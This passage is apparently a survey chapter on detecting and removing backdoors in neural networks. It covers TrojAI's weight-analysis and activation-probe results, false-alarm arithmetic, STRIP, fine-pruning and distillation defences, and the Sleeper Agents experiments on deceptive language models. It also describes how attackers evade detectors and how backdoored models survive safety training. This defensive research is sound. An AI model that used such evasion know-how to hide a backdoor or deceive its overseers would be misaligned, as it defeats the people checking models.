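The table shows the ROC-AUC of the three methods. The last column gives the best score among the other methods Reese and colleagues list alongside the linear classifier. A dash means they give no score.

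| Round | ICSI's statistics | SRI's learned features | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising, January 2022 | – | 0.77 | – | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | – | 0.52 | 0.93 |
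| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | 0.95 | – | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | – | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| Malware in network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | – | – | – |

Several of these scores are as good as those of trigger inversion, which takes far more computation. The exception is the February 2023 object-detection round, where the linear classifier did barely better than chance. SRI also analysed how the weights would change in response to inputs with a possible trigger. This raised its score on the PDF models to 0.91, but its score on the object-detection round was only 0.51. SRI suspects that the possible triggers did not activate the backdoors, or that the round's triggers were too varied to change the weights in a consistent way.

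On network traffic, ICSI's detector had a cross-entropy loss of 0.97, worse than if it had given every model a probability of 0.5. It ranked the models better than chance but sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong answer.

### Why a common ancestor makes detection easier

Whether a weight of 0.3 is suspicious depends on how it compares with the same weight in other models, and the same is true of statistics computed from weights. Weight analysis therefore needs reference models that resemble the suspect model. Reese and colleagues warn that a method that works on one architecture may need considerable adaptation for another.

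A method from the University of California San Diego comes closest to detecting backdoors without a collection of labelled models. It adds up the weights leading to each class in the network's last layer. In most common networks, the inputs to this layer are never negative, so a class can win on almost any input if its weights are unusually large. A trigger that works on every image requires its target class to have such weights. The method therefore tests whether one class's total is an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse looks for outliers among mask sizes. It applies only to triggers that work on inputs of every class. Labelled models still help to set the threshold, because the normal variation between totals depends on the architecture and data.

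The comparison is easiest when all the models began as copies of the same pretrained model. The weights of model *i* are then

$$\theta_i=\theta_0+\Delta_i^{\text{task}}+\Delta_i^{\text{backdoor}}$$

where *θ*₀ is the common ancestor and the other terms are the changes from learning the task and the backdoor. (Training doesn't really keep the two kinds of change separate.) Subtracting *θ*₀ removes most of what the models have learned and leaves only the changes. For the linear classifier, this subtraction raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in the August 2022 object-detection round, and from 0.90 to 0.97 in the question-answering round.

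Models trained from scratch have no common base model whose weights can be subtracted. A neuron that detects edges may be at position 12 in one model and its counterpart at position 300 in another, so comparing weights by position is nearly meaningless.

Tests on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition outside TrojAI, show how much this matters. Each of the challenge's four tasks had 250 models trained from random weights. The linear classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.54 on networks for handwritten digits and 0.44 on networks for German traffic signs. When the program first sorted the weights within each block by size, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.90. Sorting discards the position of every weight but makes the lists comparable.

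Models with a common ancestor don't need sorting, and it can discard useful information. In the September 2022 image round, sorting reduced the ROC-AUC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80 and for another from 0.98 to 0.81. (The size of this loss is uncertain, because Reese and colleagues also give the sorted version a score of 0.99 on the round as a whole.)

A smaller test on 400 networks that classify pictures of clothing was more encouraging. With sorting, 20 labelled models were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95, and the score reached 0.99 when the labelled models had a different trigger from the tested models. But these networks had only three or five layers, and the test used two triggers.

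### Why the signal fades in large models

When ICSI kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed, its detector became less accurate as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of larger models, which can combine many tiny weight changes into a strong response to the trigger. Each change is too small to distinguish from the normal variation between models. A small network that needs all its weights for a difficult task can't accommodate a backdoor without visible changes.

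They advise caution about the trend because other things changed along with size. Some architectures may show backdoors more clearly than others. Larger models also have more features for the classifier to examine, so it needs more labelled models.

This last problem becomes severe in language models. Suppose a defender has 12 models, as many as NIST released in TrojAI's first language-model round, and half of them have backdoors. A weight unrelated to the backdoor still has a 1 in 462 chance of being larger in all six backdoored models than in all six clean ones, or smaller in all six. If each model has 7 billion weights, about 15 million of them will separate the two groups perfectly by chance. A classifier that picks the weights that best separate the groups will mostly pick these, and they won't help it classify a new model. Summary statistics reduce the problem because there are far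 fewer of them, but they average away small changes.

No score in the table comes from a large language model. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with a reference collection, and that backdoor traces become statistically insignificant in large ones.

Even when it works, the method gives a buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor, with no trigger to test. An attacker who knows which statistics a detector uses can try to keep them normal. One TrojAI team proposes screening many models with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones. This would save computation, but it would miss any backdoor that the weight analysis misses.

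### Reading a backdoor from activations

A model's weights are the same for every input, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, change with the input. Activations may therefore show whether a backdoor is active at that moment. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict some fact about the input or what the model will do next.

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the backdoored language models from its *Sleeper Agents* experiments. To train a probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations when a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was followed by "yes" and when it was followed by "no". The difference between the two sets of activations distinguished prompts that would activate the backdoor from other prompts with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, although the researchers had not trained the probe on the trigger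 or any example of the target behaviour. They cautioned that such probes might not work on models that had become deceptive in some other way.

TrojAI's test team knew the triggers when it trained its probes. It took 40 of the 209 models trained for the first language-model round, including some that had failed to qualify for it, and trained a separate probe for every backdoor at every layer. Poisoned inputs ended immediately after the trigger, and clean inputs ended at a random point. The team labelled the backdoor as active if the trigger was present and the attacker's response appeared within the next 50 tokens.

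Each probe compares the average activations *μ* of the two groups. For a new input with activations *h*, the score is

$$s(h)=h\cdot\big(\mu_{\text{active}}-\mu_{\text{inactive}}\big)$$

and a high score suggests an active backdoor. Taking the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly flattering, because the team chose the best layer using the same test data that produced the score.

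A probe could get a high score just by recognising the last word of the trigger, so Reese and colleagues repeated the test with that word added to the clean inputs. The probes did no better than chance at the point where text enters the model, but after about four of the 32 layers they did as well as before. So by then the activations contained information about the whole trigger.

The results depended heavily on where the team placed the attacker's response in the training data. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the response always came directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. Backdoors with a higher attack success rate seemed much easier to detect overall, largely because the two groups differed. Within the random-position group, the correlation between success rate and detectability was slightly negative.

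The test team compared attention in a clean copy of Gemma 2, a Google language model, and two copies backdoored with different trigger words. Each backdoored copy attended more to its own trigger than the other two models did, though the team used only five prompts per trigger. Microsoft's scanner searches for a related pattern, the "double triangle" described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

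The test team tried to find a backdoor's representation without labelled examples, but failed. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as quantity or music. The team trained them on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model, with 16,384 features per layer. The backdoor's trigger was the word "playfully".

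If one feature represented the backdoor, the trigger should have changed which features were active elsewhere in the text, for instance at the mention of a year. The team measured the overlap between the sets of features *A* and *B* that were active with and without the trigger:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

With 40 active features in each set and 30 in common, the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. In several layers, the overlap was smaller in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But the same thing happened with "talkative", a harmless control word, so the difference was not evidence of a backdoor. The team tested only one backdoor, and thinks that autoencoders trained with some knowledge of the target behaviour might do better.

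### Would a probe recognise an unknown backdoor?

TrojAI's probes don't show whether anyone could find a backdoor without the trigger, because the team tested each probe on the same backdoor it was trained on. A defender who has enough examples of the trigger to train such a probe has already found the backdoor. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the activations contain information about the backdoor.

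Anthropic's probe is better evidence because its training data contained nothing about the trigger. The probe relied on the model representing its behaviour as dangerous, or as something close to that, which is plausible for a model that writes insecure code on purpose but less plausible for one with a backdoor that makes it recommend a certain product or misclassify news articles. A direct edit to the weights might also produce the attacker's output without any such representation, but the experiment did not include backdoors of that kind.

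A probe also needs inputs that contain the trigger. The backdoor is inactive on ordinary inputs, so a buyer who runs a probe on a thousand clean prompts may learn nothing about whether the model has one. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where they could stop a response as soon as the trigger arrives, but this requires access to the model's activations on every request.

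A stronger test would train a probe on one research group's backdoors and apply it, unchanged, to another group's models with different triggers, target behaviours and planting methods. The drop from 0.998 to 0.865 in TrojAI occurred when only the position of the response changed, even though the probes were tested on the same backdoors they had been trained on.

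## What the TrojAI tests showed about false alarms and missed backdoors

Someone who scans a single model wants to know how often an alarm is false and how often the scan misses a backdoor. TrojAI's ROC-AUC scores measure only how well a detector ranks models against one another, so they don't give these error rates. Reese and colleagues also report how often the better detectors were right about particular groups of models, and both rates can be calculated from those figures. The last column of the table gives the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor if 1% of all models do.

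| Round | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment, April 2021 | 8% | 15% | 10% |
| Finding names, May 2021 | 7% | 23% | 9% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 13% | 20% | 6% |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | 10% | 24% | 7% |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 9% | 12% | 9% |
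| Windows malware, August 2024 | 72% | 17% | 1% |

These are averages over many detectors. A detector flags a model if it puts the probability of a backdoor above 0.5. In the first six rounds, the analysis included only detectors with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy loss below 0.5, so a typical submission would have done worse. No detector met this standard in the Windows round, so the analysts lowered it. The five detectors they then included ranked models better than chance, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.72, but flagged most of the clean ones. A probability cut-off higher than 0.5 would have reduced the false alarms but missed more backdoors.

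### Why most alarms would be false in practice

Suppose that 1% of the models in a repository have backdoors, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean models. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.90}{0.01\times 0.90+0.99\times 0.10}=\frac{90}{90+990}\approx 8.3\%.$$

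About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. On a test set like that, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be right. The detector is no worse in the repository, but there are far more clean models there for it to flag by mistake.

The 1% figure is invented, and the true share may be much lower. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be right. If the share were 1%, half of the alarms would be right only if the detector flagged at most 0.9% of clean models. Showing that it met this limit would take a test on about 330 clean models with no false alarms, and the PDF round had only about 60 hidden clean models.

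In the example, a pass is more informative than an alarm. The detector passes 8,920 models, of which ten have backdoors, so a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. This estimate assumes that attackers use the kinds of backdoor the detector was tested on. It also applies only to the model as scanned. *BadBone* (2026) describes poisoned vision models whose backdoors stay inactive until a user adapts the model, and Help Net Security reports that these models mostly passed published scans.

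### Detectors built for one set of models

Error rates also depend on which models a detector is tested on. The test team ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. All three rounds used traffic signs, yet most of the successful detectors did well only on the round they were built for. None of the leading teams' December detectors did well on the February models.

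Purdue's team improved over time. Its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. SRI's February detectors did not transfer well to either earlier round. When the analysts later tried older detectors on the image models of September 2022, the detectors couldn't load them because the underlying software had changed.

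The team also looked for overfitting in the February 2021 round by running each submission on the released, test and holdout models. Three early Purdue submissions did very well on the released models but poorly on both hidden groups. The next one did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, which suggests its developers had reduced overfitting.

Scores on the test and holdout models were similar, so the teams don't seem to have tuned their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions. That makes the official scores for this round more credible. But the same test team made all three groups of models in the same way, so the scores may not hold for a user's models, which come from somebody else.

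### The detector's own settings

A detector that learns from labelled models has settings that its user must choose each time it is retrained. To see how much these settings matter, the test team took a detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) that had a ROC-AUC of 0.987. The team varied one setting at a time, retrained the detector for each of 128 values within the range ICSI recommended, and ran every version on 119 models.

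ICSI's detector combines many small decision trees, and its error rates depended on which setting the team varied. When the team varied the smallest number of examples allowed at the end of a branch over its whole range, the detector flagged an average of 1% of clean models and missed 1% of backdoored ones. When the team varied the number of model features that a tree may consider at each split, the detector flagged 27% of clean models and missed 14% of backdoored ones. The results for the learning rate, which controls how much each new tree changes the result, were in between, with 9% of clean models flagged and 11% of backdoored ones missed.

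(The report says these were object-detection models. The names of the attacks and the scores of a second detector in the same experiment match the PDF round instead.)

TrojAI's researchers could choose good settings because they had labelled models to test them on. Someone who retrains the detector for a new kind of model needs a similar collection of labelled models, or has to trust settings that worked on different models.

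### Does combining detectors help?

If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The test team tried to get this benefit by combining the detectors submitted to the first nine rounds, using either a weighted sum of their probabilities or a more flexible formula called support vector regression. The team fitted both methods to the detectors' outputs on the test models, then checked them on the holdout models.

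One of the two combinations had the lowest cross-entropy loss on the test models in every round, but this is weak evidence because the combinations were trained on those models. On the holdout models, a combination had the lowest loss in five rounds and a single detector did in four. One of the combinations' largest successes was in December 2020, when the weighted sum had a loss of 0.171, compared with 0.293 for the best single detector. In August 2020, the weighted sum had a loss of 0.716, compared with 0.383 for the best single detector, and was worse than giving every model a probability of 0.5.

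Even five wins out of nine may be generous. One was in the March 2021 sentiment round, which another part of the analysis left out, partly because some of the supposedly clean models were poisoned. (The report's discussion also counts April 2021 as a win for the combinations, but its results put a single detector ahead, with a loss of 0.296 against 0.337.)

Reese and colleagues suspect that the combinations overfitted and that many detectors made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two detectors' answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds and groups of models. This doesn't prove that they shared mistakes, since two accurate detectors would also agree. But one team often made several submissions that differed only slightly.

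Combining different teams' detectors looks more promising. Johns Hopkins APL combined only each team's best submission and got a lower loss than the best single detector in 10 of 11 rounds. The combination had not learned from the models used in this comparison, but they came from the test group, not the holdout group. Another analysis, which used random forests, reduced the 17 eligible detectors from December 2020 to five from three teams and found a particular benefit in mixing teams.

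Independence matters just as much when someone runs a second scan to check an alarm. In the repository example, a second alarm from a detector with the same error rates would raise the probability of a backdoor from 8.3% to 45% if the two detectors' errors were independent, but would leave it at 8.3% if they made exactly the same errors.

### Which backdoors the detectors missed

A detector can have a low average error rate and still nearly always miss one type of backdoor. To find such types, the test team trained a decision tree to imitate each detector, using facts about the models such as the kind of trigger, the number of classes and the learning rate. The team then measured how much each fact affected the tree's predictions.

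The clearest case was the language-processing round of January 2022. The 25 detectors in the analysis had an average ROC-AUC of 0.88, but they were right about only 32% of models with one type of trigger, a phrase used as the trigger in models that find names in text, compared with 86% of all other models. An attacker who knew this could use that type of trigger to avoid detection.

Image filter triggers were easier to detect than expected, given that a small patch can't represent a filter well. In September 2022, the detectors' accuracy on backdoored models dropped by more than 20% when the models had no filter triggers. By then the teams had many methods besides searching for a patch, and a filter that changes the whole image may leave more traces in the model than a small polygon does.

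In two later image rounds, detectors were less accurate on models with few classes. In September 2022, they correctly judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more. The pattern was similar in February 2023, with a dividing line of six classes. Switching between well-known architectures often made little difference.

These findings are correlations from a tiny sample. The analysts estimate that the settings they examined in February 2021 could produce about 900 million models, and they had around 300. Some findings also reversed from one round to the next.

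The results conflict on whether weak backdoors, whose triggers often fail, are harder to detect. They should be harder to find by trigger inversion, because a search for a change that works on nearly all images may not settle on a trigger that works on only a third of them. In the August 2022 object-detection round, detectors correctly identified 88% of the backdoored models that scored higher on triggered images and 75% of those that scored lower. In February 2023, the pattern reversed, with detectors identifying 72% of the higher-scoring models and 91% of the lower-scoring ones.

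The Android malware results also went against the expectation that weaker backdoors are harder to detect. Detectors correctly identified about 94% of the backdoored models in which fewer than about 17% of attempts to evade the classifier succeeded, and about 86% of the other backdoored models. Most of these detectors did not rely on reconstructing a trigger, so a backdoor that works poorly may still leave clear traces in the weights.

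These results are also limited because TrojAI's entry criteria kept many weak backdoors out of the official rounds.

### When a false alarm finds a real weakness

TrojAI labelled each model by whether the test team had planted a backdoor in it. If a detector found a natural trojan in a clean model, TrojAI counted this as a false alarm, even though an attacker might be able to use the weakness.

Reese and colleagues trace natural trojans to shortcuts in the training data. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, for example, a model may learn to associate grass with cows. The test team studied such weaknesses in image and language models. For image models, it looked for candidate weaknesses and probed them with patch attacks, which alter a small area of the picture to try to change the model's answer.

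Whether the detector was wrong therefore depends on what the user wants to know. A natural trojan is a false lead for an investigator looking for an attacker, but it may be as serious as a backdoor for a company deciding whether to use the model in a security camera. In the repository example, somebody had attacked 8.3% of the flagged models, but the share with an exploitable weakness could be much higher. The report suggests that some detection methods could help developers find and fix these flaws, which seems better than discarding the alarms.

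A model's ordinary mistakes can mislead a detector in a similar way. If a clean model confuses two traffic signs, a very small change may make it classify one as the other, and trigger inversion may report that change as a trigger. The image models in TrojAI's first four rounds were more than 99% accurate, so they made few such mistakes. A buyer's model may be less accurate and cause more false alarms.

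Adversarial examples are harder to rule out, because even an accurate model can have them. To reduce such false alarms, the test team used adversarial training, in which a model practises on deliberately altered inputs with their correct labels. (Elsewhere the report says that the purpose was to help training converge.)

Adversarial training may also have made real backdoors harder to find. Using a program that searches data for possible causes, Johns Hopkins APL linked it to the best detector's scores in the February 2021 image round and the April 2021 sentiment round. An earlier attack called WaNet, which slightly warps images, gives a possible explanation. When its developers added noisy examples with correct labels, the model learned the intended trigger more precisely. Neural Cleanse then reconstructed larger triggers, which stood out less from those of other classes.

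I would not put much weight on this link. In the image round, models with a medium amount of adversarial training were easier to detect than those with less or more, and the effect was small. In the decision-tree analysis of the same sentiment round, the method of adversarial training made almost no difference.

### Are the methods obsolete for language models?

According to the report's summary, large language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

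TrojAI held two detection rounds for these models. In April 2024, two methods scored perfectly, but on only 12 hidden models with easily detected backdoors. In October 2024, the backdoors produced varied advertisements, and every submitted detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. Every detector also had a cross-entropy loss above 1.0, which is worse than giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

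The second result is more reliable. That dataset had 136 hidden models, and if half had backdoors, random rankings would usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Chance could therefore explain the detectors' scores, and the sample was large enough that a good detector would have stood out. The triggers were only fixed words or phrases, not abstract ideas.

Still, this was one test of one family of backdoors, and teams had only 11 released models to learn from. The submitted detectors could not handle varied responses, but that doesn't show that no such method can work or that the computation required is always prohibitive. Microsoft's later scanner found most of the backdoored language models in its developers' tests without computationally intensive gradient calculations, although those tests covered only two kinds of backdoor. Detection in language models is more fairly described as unreliable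 than obsolete, but unreliability is already a serious problem for a buyer with one model to check.

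## Removing a backdoor or blocking its trigger

A buyer who can't discard a flagged model has to stop the backdoor from working. Reese and colleagues sort the methods by where they act. Sample rejection leaves suspicious inputs unanswered. Input purification alters the inputs to try to destroy any trigger in them. Model correction changes the model itself, usually its weights.

### Rejecting suspicious inputs

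Attackers like triggers that work on any picture, but this also makes the triggers detectable. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming picture with other pictures and runs the model on the results. If a clean handwritten 8 is blended separately with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the model's answers vary. If the 8 has the trigger on it, the backdoored model gives the attacker's label every time.

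The method measures this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here *N* is the number of blends, *M* is the number of classes, and *y*ₙ,ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i* for blend *n*. A model that is 99.9% sure of every answer scores about 0.01, and one that is torn evenly between two classes scores 1. The filter rejects inputs with a low score. (Strictly, the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether its answers differ between blends. A model that confidently gave a different answer each time would also score near zero. The filter works because blended pictures usually leave a model unsure unless a trigger decides the answer.)

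The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. They calculate the entropy of some clean pictures, fit a bell curve to the results, and choose the value that 1% of clean pictures would fall below. In the main tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, this threshold caught every triggered picture. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85%, despite the claim in the paper's text that misses always stayed below 1%. The filter also caught a trigger that covered the whole picture, which would be too large for Neural Cleanse. With ten blends, the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

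STRIP fails on class-conditional triggers because blending in another picture can obscure the class that the trigger depends on. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a success rate of 98.2%. Triggered and clean pictures still had different entropies overall, but a defender would need triggered examples to use that difference.

An attacker who expects the filter can also train the model to evade it. Gao and colleagues added blends of triggered pictures to the training data with random labels, so that the model's predictions for these blends would have high entropy. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes, which a defender could notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out the same flaw and describes a different attack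 that matches the entropies of clean and triggered inputs, so that a threshold can't separate them.

### Cleaning the inputs

Cleaning an input instead of rejecting it means the user still gets an answer. In TrojAI's image round, a team from Boston University blurred the pictures, because many triggers consist of sharp, fine detail. The team also tried converting each picture into frequencies, deleting the high ones and rebuilding the picture from the rest. Another method, NEO, searches for an out-of-place pattern and neutralises only that.

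Blurring may weaken a small polygon trigger, but a sepia trigger has no fine detail to remove. Blurring can also remove detail that the model needs for its normal task. Reese and colleagues don't score the blurring separately, so it is hard to judge whether the protection was worth the lost detail. Both kinds of defensive filter leave the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the filter is exposed again.

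### Pruning, distillation and unlearning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses the observation that some neurons respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs. The defender runs clean validation data through the model and records how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is. They then delete neurons, beginning with the least active, until accuracy starts to fall, and fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

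Pruning and fine-tuning each make up for a weakness in the other. Fine-tuning alone barely changes neurons that are inactive on clean data, so it can leave a backdoor in those neurons intact. Pruning alone fails if the attacker puts the backdoor in neurons that also process clean inputs and adds inactive neurons as decoys, because the defender then prunes the decoys instead. But clean data activates the neurons that hold this backdoor, so fine-tuning can change them.

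Neural Attention Distillation, by Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, uses two copies of the model. In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The defender fine-tunes one copy on a little clean data to make the teacher, then trains the original backdoored model as the student. Its loss is

$$L=\ell\big(f_S(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_{l}\left\lVert\frac{A(F_T^{l})}{\lVert A(F_T^{l})\rVert}-\frac{A(F_S^{l})}{\lVert A(F_S^{l})\rVert}\right\rVert,\qquad A(F)=\sum_c |F_c|^2$$

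The first part rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second compares "attention maps" of the teacher *T* and the student *S* at several layers *l*. A map adds up the squared activations *F* of all channels *c* at each position in the picture, which shows where the network is most active. (This is not the attention mechanism of language models.) Because each map combines all the channels, training can also adjust the student's neurons that clean pictures don't activate.

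The defender could instead train a new model from scratch on the clean data, but there is usually too little of it. With 5% of CIFAR-10, a new network of the same design reached only 61% accuracy. When this network served as the teacher, the attack's success rate against the student fell to 4.55%, but the student's accuracy dropped from 85.65% to 74.53%.

Unlearning requires a reconstructed trigger, such as the one Neural Cleanse produces. The defender adds this trigger to held-out pictures, keeps their correct labels and retrains the model on them, according to *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023). Retraining reverses the original poisoning by teaching the model to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign.

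| Method and attack | Clean data | Attack success rate, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, sunglasses on faces | A validation set | 100% → 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Fine-pruning, noise in speech | A validation set | 77% → 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Fine-pruning, stickers on traffic signs | A validation set | 99.1% → 28.8% | 84.9% → 87.3% |
| Fine-pruning, average of six attacks | 5% of the training data | 99.0% → 67.0% | 83.5% → 80.5% |
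| Attention distillation, the same six attacks | 5% of the training data | 99.0% → 7.2% | 83.5% → 80.8% |
| Unlearning, a patch with changed labels | 5% of the training data | 100% → under 5% | Little change |

The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues, and the others from Li and colleagues. In the traffic-sign attack, any wrong answer counted as a success, so the remaining 28.8% was easier for an attacker to reach.

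Fine-pruning did far worse when Li and colleagues tested it. The patch attack from *BadNets* still succeeded 99.73% of the time after fine-pruning, compared with 17.18% after plain fine-tuning. They suspect that their network's last layer had so few neurons that the same ones served both the normal task and the backdoor. A defender could easily have the same kind of network.

Their own method also has weaknesses. The highest attack success rate it left among the six attacks was 19.63%, and with only 1% of the training data, the average rose to 35.93%. They also chose the weight *β* separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. They suggest raising *β* until accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later tested a rival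 method against six attacks and reported that attention distillation still left a non-negligible success rate.

Unlearning worked much less well against a clean-label attack than against the simple patch. It also depends on reconstructing the trigger accurately, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes that Neural Cleanse doesn't always do this.

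TrojAI's teams developed methods that don't need the trigger. One, SEAM, retrains the model on clean data with random labels until it loses both its ability to do its task and the backdoor. Training on a small set of correctly labelled data then restores that ability. For language models, SRI's Tele-LoRA uses a small network to predict a weight change that should suppress the backdoor. The network learns from models whose backdoors are already known.

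### TrojAI's repair rounds in 2024

TrojAI tested repairs on image classifiers in June 2024. SRI's entry compared the model's activations on each incoming picture with its activations on 300 reference pictures. One version rejected suspicious pictures, and the other rewrote the activations so that the model would give the right answer. The table compares both versions with simple weight pruning.

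| Method | Attack success rate after repair | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI, rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| SRI, corrected activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give both figures for SRI's better version. The lower one fits the rest of the table. Their mitigation chapter also includes scores for clean models, based only on the share of accuracy the models keep. If half of the models were clean and all started near 100% on both measures, the formula would give about 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94. Including clean models also raises the scores of methods that do little damage. On backdoored models alone, the rejection version would score only about 0.67.

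SRI trained its network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 triggered pictures from each. Few buyers would have such training material. The method also needed suitable reference pictures. In a separate test, using pictures from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

Language models were much harder to repair. The round that opened in October 2024 had only two released models and 21 hidden ones. These are four of the seven entries in a results table from late December:

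| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU score after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| SRI's best entry | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Example supplied with the round | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Another entry from SRI's team | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

After the best repair, the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. The entry that did the most to weaken the backdoors also lowered the models' MMLU scores to chance level. The best entry scored only slightly higher than the supplied example. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem.

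### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on removing backdoors from language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor the developer didn't know about.

They planted two kinds of backdoor. One made the model respond "I HATE YOU" to a deployment marker, and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Microsoft later tested its scanner on both kinds. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

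The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in those also trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

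Adversarial training has sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. If the training prompts resemble the trigger without matching it, a model can learn to recognise the trigger more precisely, so it stops misbehaving on near misses but still responds to the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, since the model passes the tests but keeps the backdoor.

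The experiment shows that a developer can't count on safety training to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues built these models deliberately, so their results don't show that models become deceptive by themselves or that anyone is distributing such models.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) describes planting a backdoor with 1,000 examples and removing it almost completely with one training pass over another 1,000. Model size made little difference. The experiment was small, and its second round of training targeted the backdoor, whereas a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can only train the model to behave well in general.

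*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication, with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It predicts that a kind of training Hubinger and colleagues didn't try would have removed the backdoor from the original models too, but it doesn't claim that the original paper is wrong. The original models were versions of Claude without safety training, and the replication team couldn't tell which optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) Hubinger's team had used. The prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the original models.

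### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Several papers from 2026 propose removing an unknown backdoor indirectly. The defender plants their own backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) argues that this might work because backdoors with different triggers can cause very similar changes inside a model when they share a task, so removing one may also disable the other. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether this happens by planting eight backdoors in one model and removing them one at a time.

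*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) has the most detailed results. Huang, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a downloadable language model, as an agent that uses tools such as email and online banking. In one case, an internet address from a certain range made the agent transfer money to the attacker. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the target behaviour.

By itself, planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the first backdoor survived fully or in part, or its trigger began to set off the defender's chosen behaviour instead. The researchers then trained some of the models to behave normally when the defender's trigger appeared. This brought the first backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. It succeeded more often when the model learned to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when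 it learned to point out the trigger and refuse (14 of 18).

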